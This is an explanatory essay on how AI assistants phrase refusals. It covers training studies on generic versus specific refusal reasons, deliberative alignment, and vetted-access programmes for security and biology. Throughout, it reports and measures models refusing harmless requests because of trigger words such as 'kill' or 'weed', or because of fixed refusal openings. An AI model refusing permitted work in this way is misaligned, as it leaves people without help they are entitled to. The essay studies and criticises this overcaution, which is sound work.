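Testing each prompt only once can also miss mistakes. Jordan took every prompt outside the harmful set that a model had refused and sent it four more times. Depending on the model, between 9 and 144 prompts got both refusals and other replies. To check whether a fix worked, a developer should therefore send each request several times before and after the change.

### Training on generic and specific reasons

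The other way to use reasons is in training. Kim and Kim tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, using the base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants.

Each model learned from 1,024 ordinary instructions with helpful answers and 256 harmful requests with refusals, and only the refusals differed between versions. Kim and Kim first had another model rewrite the refusals into a standard form, with a refusal statement such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request" followed by at least two sentences of reasons. They then removed the statements and made two versions of the reasons, a generic one that referred to "this kind of behavior" and a request-specific one that named the action, such as counterfeiting money.

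They tested the trained models on harmless questions from XSTest and OKTest, and on harmful requests from two other sets, AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct. The table gives the percentage of requests that each model answered after training on generic reasons and then after training on specific ones:

| Model | XSTest (harmless) | OKTest (harmless) | AdvBench (harmful) | MaliciousInstruct (harmful) |
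|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66 → 80 | 60 → 72 | 3 → 4 | 2 → 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 69 → 83 | 79 → 85 | 4 → 6 | 3 → 8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60 → 72 | 56 → 73 | 1 → 2 | 2 → 5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60 → 72 | 73 → 79 | 2 → 3 | 5 → 6 |

Specific reasons helped every model on both harmless sets, by 6 to 17 percentage points. They probably work by linking the refusal more closely to the harmful action. A model given the reason "counterfeiting money is illegal" can learn that counterfeiting is the problem, but one given "this kind of behavior is illegal" could equally associate the refusal with the words "make money".

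The models also answered slightly more of the harmful requests in all eight comparisons. Kim and Kim consider the loss of safety small, and it looked smaller when GPT-5.1 judged the replies, with Mistral's answers to MaliciousInstruct rising from 0% to 1% instead of from 3% to 8%. Whether a developer should accept the increase depends on the subject, since three more bad answers per hundred requests would matter much more for biological weapons than for shoplifting.

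The experiment doesn't compare category-level reasons with element-level ones. "This kind of behavior is illegal" is vaguer than a category-level reason because it doesn't name a policy area. Most of the training requests concerned a single action, so the specific reasons named the whole request rather than one part of it. Nobody has tested whether a model learns more from "because of the nitrogen triiodide demonstration" than from "because it involves explosives".

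### The effect of a fixed opening

The standard refusal statement made even more difference than the wording of the reason. On XSTest, Llama answered 71% of the harmless questions after training on reasons alone, 48% after training on statements alone, and 39% after training on both. The figures for Mistral were 75%, 56% and 49%. Removing the statement therefore reduced mistaken refusals in these models, while adding a reason to it did not. Moving the statement from the beginning of the refusal to the end also raised Llama's figure from 39% to 60%.

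The reasons didn't have to be long. When Kim and Kim cut each one to its first sentence, about the length of a refusal statement, Llama answered 74% of the XSTest questions. Adding more examples of bare refusals increased over-refusal. With 2,048 safety examples instead of 256, the version trained only on refusal statements answered 16% of the questions, while the version trained only on reasons answered 70%.

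Kim and Kim then tested whether the problem came from the refusal wording or would occur with any repeated opening. They trained models with the friendly phrase "Thank you for asking!" in front of every reason. Llama's compliance on XSTest fell from 71% to 44%, and Mistral's fell from 75% to 55%. Asked how to fix a cracked pipe, a model trained this way thanked the user and recommended a plumber, while a model trained on reasons alone explained how to use epoxy putty. The models had apparently learned to treat the phrase as the start of a refusal and to use it whenever a question looked risky.

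Varying the refusal statement helped only partly. With 15 different phrasings followed by the same reasons, Llama answered 55% of the questions instead of 39%, and Mistral 63% instead of 49%. Gemma didn't improve. But Mistral also answered 10% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, up from 1%.

Another experiment tested whether models could learn to associate a refusal statement with a single word. Each of the 256 harmful requests contained "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" or "shoot", with about 51 requests per word. Kim and Kim trained five versions of each model, one for each word. In each version's training data, the refusal statement appeared only in replies to requests with that word, and the other replies gave only reasons. The researchers then asked 50 harmless questions for each word.

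When the statement was paired with "steal", Mistral's compliance with harmless "steal" questions fell from 68% to 40%. When it was paired with "shoot", Llama's compliance with "shoot" questions fell from 88% to 72%, while the other four versions of Llama still answered at least 88% of them. The results for "money" are less convincing. Llama's compliance with "money" questions fell from 60% to 36% when the statement was paired with "money", but it also fell to 42% with any of the other words, a difference of only three answers out of 50.

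This experiment deliberately produced the kind of cluster that the employee found in the invented log. A developer who finds that "kill" accounts for most of the mistakes should therefore check the training examples that contain the word, especially whether the replies all begin the same way. The developer can then replace those openings with specific reasons and add harmless requests that contain "kill", with full answers.

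### How far the training results apply

The main experiments used models that are small by current standards, with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Kim and Kim repeated the comparison of statements and reasons on two larger models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, and again got the fewest mistaken refusals from reasons alone. They didn't repeat the comparison of generic and specific reasons on the larger models.

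Commercial training also involves far more data and several further stages. Meta's assistant version of Llama-3.1-8B answered 85% of the harmless XSTest questions, more than any version Kim and Kim trained from the same base model. Meta hasn't published enough about its training data to show why. The experiment shows that repeated openings can cause over-refusal in small models, but not that they cause the remaining mistakes in products such as ChatGPT or Claude.

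Training on reasons alone also has a practical drawback. When asked how to blow up a house, the resulting model replies that this "is highly illegal and dangerous" without saying that it won't help. Most people would understand that as a refusal, but the omission could be confusing when a request has several parts.

Operators usually can't retrain a model, but they can put examples in its instructions. Kim and Kim gave base models five sample exchanges, three of which involved harmful requests. Llama answered 81% of the harmless XSTest questions when the sample replies to harmful requests gave only reasons, and 52% when they also included refusal statements. An operator whose instructions contain sample refusals could try removing the refusal statements and keeping the reasons, though the effect might be smaller for an assistant that has already had safety training.

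### Training models to reason from written rules

In Kim and Kim's experiments, the reasons were part of the replies. Developers can also train a model to work out its reasons before it replies. In December 2024, OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, which teaches a model the text of the safety rules and how to apply them. It used the method for o1 and its successor o3, in these steps:

1. OpenAI trained a model to be helpful, without any safety data.
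2. It gave the model safety-related requests together with the relevant rules, and collected the model's reasoning and answers.
3. Another model, which could see the rules, filtered out poor examples.
4. OpenAI deleted the rules from the prompts and trained the model on the remaining reasoning and answers, so that the model learned to recall the rules by itself.
5. The model practised on more requests, and a scoring model with access to the rules rewarded good answers.

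Earlier methods used written rules only to decide which answers to reward, so the model had to infer the rules from examples. OpenAI reported that o1 did better than GPT-4o both at refusing disguised harmful requests and at answering harmless XSTest questions. Yuan and colleagues explain that GPT-5's safe-completion training built on o1's training method and mainly changed how OpenAI rewarded the answers.

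Researchers outside OpenAI have had mixed results with smaller models. *STAR-1* (2025) describes an open version of deliberative alignment that uses about 1,000 examples and a written policy for each of eight safety categories. According to *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), such projects often train a model on reasoning written by a stronger model, whereas OpenAI's model learned from its own reasoning.

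*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports that a small reasoning model refused 1.6% of harmless XSTest prompts before safety training and 36.4% after training on the *STAR-1* data. Another safety method, SafePath, raised the rate to 41.2%, so the written policies may not be the cause. A model can also learn to reason from rules and still react to single words. In an example from *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026), a model with the *STAR-1* training refused a harmless request because it contained the word "weed".

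Jin and colleagues tested more directly whether detailed rules cause the problem. They gave three models a long set of safety rules and told them to cite the relevant ones before answering. All three became less helpful on harmless XSTest questions. Jin and colleagues suggest that the rules made the models look for dangerous words, such as "eliminate" in a question about eliminating jobs. A short general rule with a few example cases worked better than the long list. A model that has to search for a rule to cite may be more likely to find one, so it may be safer for the model to decide whether to refuse first and look up the rule afterwards. The cited rule would then have to be the one the decision relied on.

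Jin and colleagues also used example cases in training. Their method gives a model a reward of −1 for answering a harmful request, 0 for refusing without reasoning, and 1 for refusing with reasoning. Two small models trained this way resisted attacks better and answered slightly more harmless questions, with XSTest scores rising from 88.0% to 89.1% and from 88.8% to 91.2%. The reward doesn't depend on whether the reasoning is correct. Jin and colleagues found that it usually was, but a developer that wanted to use the reasoning as tags in a log would need to check it.

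*PolicyAlign* (2026) trains models directly from a written policy. It reports less over-refusal than earlier methods such as ordinary training on sample refusals, which had cut one small model's compliance with harmless but risky-looking requests from 94.4% to 81.6%. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) leaves the model unchanged and supplies written rules while it is answering. The model considers rules about being helpful, then safety rules, and then checks its plan against both. A developer could therefore correct a badly worded rule without retraining the model.

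Anthropic has studied the effect of training models on the reasons for their rules as well as the rules themselves. In a 2026 experiment, it trained two models on documents that explained the same cheese preferences differently, one set by affordability and the other by support for America. Both models then had identical training on the preferences, but each applied the value from its own documents more widely when answering new questions. In other work from May 2026, Anthropic found that demonstrations of good behaviour were often not enough, and that it worked well to teach Claude to explain why some actions were better. Neither result is about over-refusal, but both suggest that training a model on the reasons for a rule may help it apply the rule more sensibly to unfamiliar requests.

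### Reasons in training and reasons shown to users

Evidence about reasons in training doesn't show which reasons users should see. Kim and Kim measured whether models answered harmless questions, and no users took part. In the studies of how users react to refusals, nobody trained a model on the wording that users preferred. A specific reason might make a model more accurate without helping users, or the reverse.

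A developer can also choose the reasons used in training separately from the explanation shown to users. It could train a model on specific reasons and show users a template, as OpenAI did in its example of the coded request. It could also leave the training alone and change only the explanation. *ALTSTEER* (2026) does this while trying to preserve the model's decisions about what to refuse. This can make a refusal more useful to read, but it doesn't correct a mistaken one.

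Models tend to write in the style of their training examples, so a model trained on refusals that name the dangerous ingredient will probably name it to users too. To get the training benefit of specific reasons without this leakage, the developer has to put them in the model's hidden reasoning or train the model to leave them out of its replies, and then check what the model writes.

Attempts to reduce over-refusal can change the reasons that users see. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) includes a five-point scale for the severity of refusals, on which a clear refusal with minimal explanation scores 3 and one that explicitly cites policy scores 4, a worse score. If a developer rewarded a model for low scores, the model could improve by answering more harmless requests or by refusing without citing policy. In the second case, the remaining mistaken refusals would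 be harder for users to understand and for employees to sort.

An experiment could separate the effect of training a model on specific reasons from the effect of showing those reasons to users. Researchers would train one copy of a model on generic reasons and another on specific ones, then show users each copy's refusals with either a generic or a specific reason. They would count mistaken refusals on a benchmark and ask users which part of the request they would change. The training should affect the number of mistaken refusals, and the displayed reason should affect the users' answers. The researchers would need to include mistaken refusals as well as correct ones, because a user who reads that the word "kill" caused a refusal can report that, and an employee can match the report to the tag in the log.

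## Choosing a reason for each kind of request and reader

Anyone writing refusals, or a model's instructions for refusing, can choose the wording by asking five questions in order. The order is a suggestion based on the evidence so far, and no developer has adopted it as policy.

| Question | Design it favours | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the writer know what caused the refusal? | If not, a category-level reason worded as a suspicion, or an admission that the cause is unknown | The user can't tell what to change |
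| Has the user stated an intention to harm someone else? | If so, a template, or a category that the user has already named | A novelist whom the assistant has misread gets the least explanation |
| Would naming the element give the user hazardous detail? | If not, an element-level reason; if so, the narrowest description that gives nothing away | Honest users lose the detail that would help them most |
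| Does a published rule fit, and did the decision rely on it? | If so, a rule citation added to the reason | It can sound like an accusation, and a broad rule adds little |
| Can somebody review the decision? | If so, a link to the reviewer; if not, something else to try | A link to a form that nobody reads wastes the user's time |

The cause comes first because a false reason is still false when it is carefully worded. Stated intent comes before leakage because someone who has announced a plan to hurt people shouldn't get help finding the limit, even if each detail looks minor. The last two questions only add to a reason the writer has already chosen.

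In the chemistry teacher's case, the model itself refused, the teacher has no harmful purpose, and the demonstration's name was already on the list. The refusal would be "I can't help with the nitrogen triiodide demonstration because rule 12 bars instructions for making explosives", with a link to the rule.

A fixed procedure has drawbacks. Askell and Carlsmith write that clear rules make violations easier to identify and manipulation harder, but often fail to anticipate situations. The five questions at least let a reviewer see where a bad refusal went wrong. The writer must still judge whether a detail is hazardous, and a cautious writer will be tempted to answer yes every time. Askell and Carlsmith warn that being unhelpful is never "trivially safe", and the same is true of withholding a reason.

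### Six requests

When a user asks for the full lyrics of a named song and a published copyright rule covers the request, a suitable refusal is "I can't give the full lyrics because they're under copyright, but I can summarise the song or discuss a particular line", with the word "copyright" linked to the rule. The assistant may be wrong about the copyright. If the song is a hymn from 1850, for example, the stated reason gives the user something to correct, which "Sorry, I can't help with that" would not.

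A novelist asks for a chapter in which two characters in their forties have sex. The writing site's published rules allow romance but not graphic sex. The assistant can write the chapter and add, "I ended the scene at the bedroom door because this site's rules don't allow explicit sex." The note interrupts the fiction, and some novelists will find it prudish. Without it, the novelist might mistake the fade-out for a stylistic choice and keep asking for a bolder draft.

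The security researcher's case is harder because a classifier usually makes the decision. *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) reproduces a message from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Helton had asked it to find interesting patterns in the new configuration options for git hooks, scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves or shares code. Claude Code replied that the request "appears to violate our Usage Policy", linked to the whole policy, and gave the address of a form to request an adjustment.

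This message names a category and offers a next step, but it accuses the user based on an automatic check. It also omits the distinction Anthropic had published by July 2026 between blocked uses that were prohibited, such as writing ransomware, and blocked uses that were high-risk but dual-use, such as exploiting vulnerabilities, which have legitimate defensive applications. Researchers could not use the self-service application to get the block on prohibited uses adjusted, so anyone deciding whether to apply needed to know which kind of block they had met.

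A better message would be "An automatic check flagged this as possible exploit work. It sometimes flags legitimate work too. If you're authorised to test this system, you can apply for verified access. If this isn't security testing, please report the mistake." However, the researcher still won't know which line of code caused the block, and some people will apply for access when they only needed to report an error.

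A biologist pastes a laboratory protocol involving a virus, asks why it keeps failing, and gets an answer from a weaker model. Anthropic explains that such requests are difficult to judge because making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Pointing to one step of the protocol could confirm which step matters, so the refusal should name only the restricted area, which Anthropic has already made public: "This model doesn't help with most virology protocols, including legitimate ones, so a less capable model is answering. Researchers can apply for verified access." Of the six readers, the biologist loses the most, because the message doesn't help to repair the protocol or to show that the classifier misread it.

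Suppose a retailer confidentially instructs its assistant not to discuss the coming closure of its Mill Street shop, and a customer asks whether that shop will close. As with the secret merger, the assistant should give the same reply whether or not there is anything to hide: "I can't discuss plans for individual shops, but customer services can take your question." The drawback is that a customer who asks about a shop that is staying open also gets no answer.

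OpenAI's safeguards for users are weak in this case. OpenAI commits to transparency about important rules and reasons in its own consumer products, but only encourages operators to do the same. It notes that users can always turn to its own products instead, but ChatGPT can't tell the customer what the retailer is planning. OpenAI also expects operators whose rules are too restrictive to lose business to competitors, but customers won't leave because of a restriction they don't know about.

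The procedure fits worst when someone in distress asks for information that they might use to hurt themselves. A bare refusal could be the worst reply here, so the question about stated intent covers only harm to other people. The assistant should respond to the person first: "I'm sorry you're in so much pain, and I'm glad you wrote. I won't talk about ways to hurt yourself, but I'd like to help you get through tonight. Are you in immediate danger?" It should also give the local emergency and crisis numbers. OpenAI's ban on asking about intent doesn't rule out asking about immediate danger, because that question is about the person's safety and the answer won't change what the assistant withholds.

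This reply says openly what the assistant won't do, but it omits the rule and the review link because "this breaks our policy" would sound like a reprimand. A nurse who asked about overdoses for work might find the reply intrusive and would have to explain why they asked. The writer should also avoid turning the reply into a script. Askell and Carlsmith warn about the rule "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics." A model that follows this rule even when it doesn't serve the person may learn that it cares more about covering itself than about meeting their needs.

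### Different detail for different readers

The user is only one of the people who may need to know why a request failed. The developer can attach several reasons to the same refusal and control who sees each one:

| Reader | What the reader wants to do | Suitable detail |
|---|---|---|
| User | Change the request, go elsewhere or complain | The reason that the five questions favour |
| Operator's developers | Find faults in their own instructions and software | The policy label, the request's identification number and the model that answered |
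| Vetted professional | Continue authorised work | The level of access the work needs, and the element if that access covers it |
| Outside auditor | Check whether reasons are true and consistent | A sample of refusals with internal tags and the results of removal tests, in confidence |

For the biologist's protocol, the user would be given virology as the general reason for the refusal. The operator's programmers would receive the machine-readable label for biology. If Anthropic's service couldn't pass the request to another model, perhaps because that model was overloaded, Anthropic might also name a model for them to retry directly. A virologist with approved access could learn which step caused the problem. An auditor could see that the same step had caused 300 refusals that month, 280 of them mistaken (the figures are invented).

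Giving professionals and auditors more specific reasons is mostly a proposal. Anthropic names three independent organisations that have tested and evaluated its models: the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. That testing is not the same as checking whether the explanations given to refused users were true.

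Separating the readers disadvantages the user, who gets the vaguest account of the decision even though it affects them most. A developer could also tell users nothing and justify it by saying that someone else has the details. The user's version should therefore be as specific as the five questions allow, whatever the other readers receive.

### Vetted-access programmes

Some requests can't be sorted by their content. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) argues that the same question can be harmless or harmful depending on who asks it and why. A system without this information will refuse some honest people and help some dangerous ones. The paper proposes detecting such questions and then verifying the user.

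Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, make a similar case for biology, arguing that keyword filters and output checks are poorly suited to it because nobody can yet reliably predict what a biological design will do. They propose three tiers of checks modelled on banks' anti-money-laundering rules, with research institutions vouching for their users. If they are right about prediction, an element-level reason in biology may often be wrong as well as risky, because a classifier that can't identify which design is dangerous can't reliably identify which part of it is dangerous.

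Knowing who someone is doesn't establish what they intend, and a trusted employee can misuse access or lose a password. Institutional vouching also favours people who belong to an institution, so a self-taught researcher with a good purpose could fail a check that a careless professor passes.

Anthropic and OpenAI both run programmes of this kind. Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes access for vetted security teams and life scientists. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. If Fable 5.2 refuses a virologist whom Mythos 5.2 would help, "I can't do this" is misleading, because the model can do it and the company lacks proof of who is asking. "I can't help with this unless you have verified access" is more accurate, although it describes the user's status rather than any part of the request.

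Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three levels for security work:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, developing exploits | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
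| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Individuals prove their identity with an official photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A company's red team, which attacks the company's systems to find weaknesses, must also show evidence such as professional certificates or a redacted test report. The team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government. It normally requires members to let it keep their data so that it can monitor for misuse.

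Approval changes only the cybersecurity safeguards, so a security engineer who asks about a biological virus faces the same biology restrictions as anyone else. Anthropic's separate Life Sciences Verification Program gives life science professionals more permissive biology safeguards on the Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models.

OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* described three levels of access in June 2026. Everyone could use GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, verified defenders could use it with more precise ones, and a smaller group could use GPT-5.5-Cyber for work such as authorised penetration testing. OpenAI warned that buying a contract would not guarantee access to GPT-5.5-Cyber.

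For biology, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is open to organisations whose research purpose fits their institutional mission. Members must report suspected misuse of their access within 24 hours. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers a less restricted service to selected institutions that have contracts with the company. It acknowledges that the standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work.

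### What applicants learn about the restrictions

Applicants to Anthropic's cybersecurity programme can read which activities each level permits and which are off limits at every level, even to fully vetted professionals. The latter include denial-of-service attacks, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious intent.

OpenAI's biology form is less informative. It lists approved uses, such as vaccine development, genomics and supervised teaching, but not the requests that the ordinary safeguards block, so a biologist can't tell from the form whether an experiment needs special access.

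Neither company promises that approval will end refusals. Anthropic tells approved users to expect some permitted work to be blocked. When this happens, it advises them to check that an administrator has turned on their access and that their access level covers the task. OpenAI advises similar checks, and reporting the problem to Support if they don't help. Approved professionals can therefore expect fewer refusals, but no fuller explanation of those that remain.

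The refusal of an application also needs a reason. In October 2026, an earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed five kinds of factor that could count against an organisation:

- the nature of its work
- whether Anthropic could verify it
- the legal and regulatory environment it operates in, including the risk that someone could compel it to share access
- who the work is ultimately for, with more caution about military, intelligence and law enforcement customers
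- the level of access it wants

The current version omits this list and tells unsuccessful applicants that they can reapply after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence. Neither version commits Anthropic to telling applicants which factor decided the outcome. This leaves a rejected company in much the same position as the chemistry teacher who was given a category-level reason. It may collect more certificates when the obstacle was its customers. Anthropic has some grounds for caution, because a company that knew which fact had counted against it could hide that fact next time. But telling an applicant "we couldn't verify your business registration" would rarely help anyone cheat.

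### Failures to look for

Specific reasons can gradually become templates. A writer may start with "This model doesn't help with most virology protocols", change "virology protocols" to "biology" after a complaint about leakage, and change that to "sensitive topics" after another. Each change looks prudent, and nobody has a reason to reverse it. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters*, a help page for an older model, gives a single explanation for blocks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A pharmacist and a reactor engineer whose requests were blocked would both learn only that their requests matched patterns associated with these threats.

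An operator can detect drift by sending test requests with different restricted items each month and recording whether the refusal message still changes with the item. Counting distinct sentences is not enough, because a model can phrase "I can't help with that" in many ways.

A model may also give different reasons for the same request, which confuses honest users and helps anyone who keeps asking to learn more. If a model names the hazardous element in 20% of its refusals and gives only the category in the rest, a person who sends the request ten times has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of seeing the element named at least once, assuming the replies are independent. Leakage therefore depends more on the most revealing reply than on the usual one. The developer can reduce the problem by choosing the reason once, when the system makes the decision, and reusing it if the same request returns.

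Differences between products aren't necessarily errors, because models can have different safeguards. The tester should compare reasons from the same model, with the same instructions and level of access, before treating a difference as a fault.

Detail meant for one reader can reach another through ordinary software. A programmer fixing a bug might display an internal tag on the customer's screen, or a vetted analyst might paste a detailed refusal into a shared document. Access can also spread beyond its intended users. On Anthropic's Team plans, Defense Access applies to every user in the organisation, not only security staff. Larger customers can restrict it to particular roles or workspaces, and Anthropic advises keeping each access level in a separate workspace.

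Both companies also restrict what approved organisations can pass on. OpenAI bars them from extending access to customers. Anthropic allows an approved security firm to apply to serve clients, but the clients may receive only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed, not the model's raw output. These rules mainly restrict access to the model's answers, but they would also keep a detailed refusal from reaching a client who has not passed the checks.

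An operator can test whether a field meant only for its programmers stays private by putting a harmless marker in it, such as "blue-heron-47". If the marker appears on a customer's screen, in an exported conversation or in a support email, a real reason in that field would appear there too.
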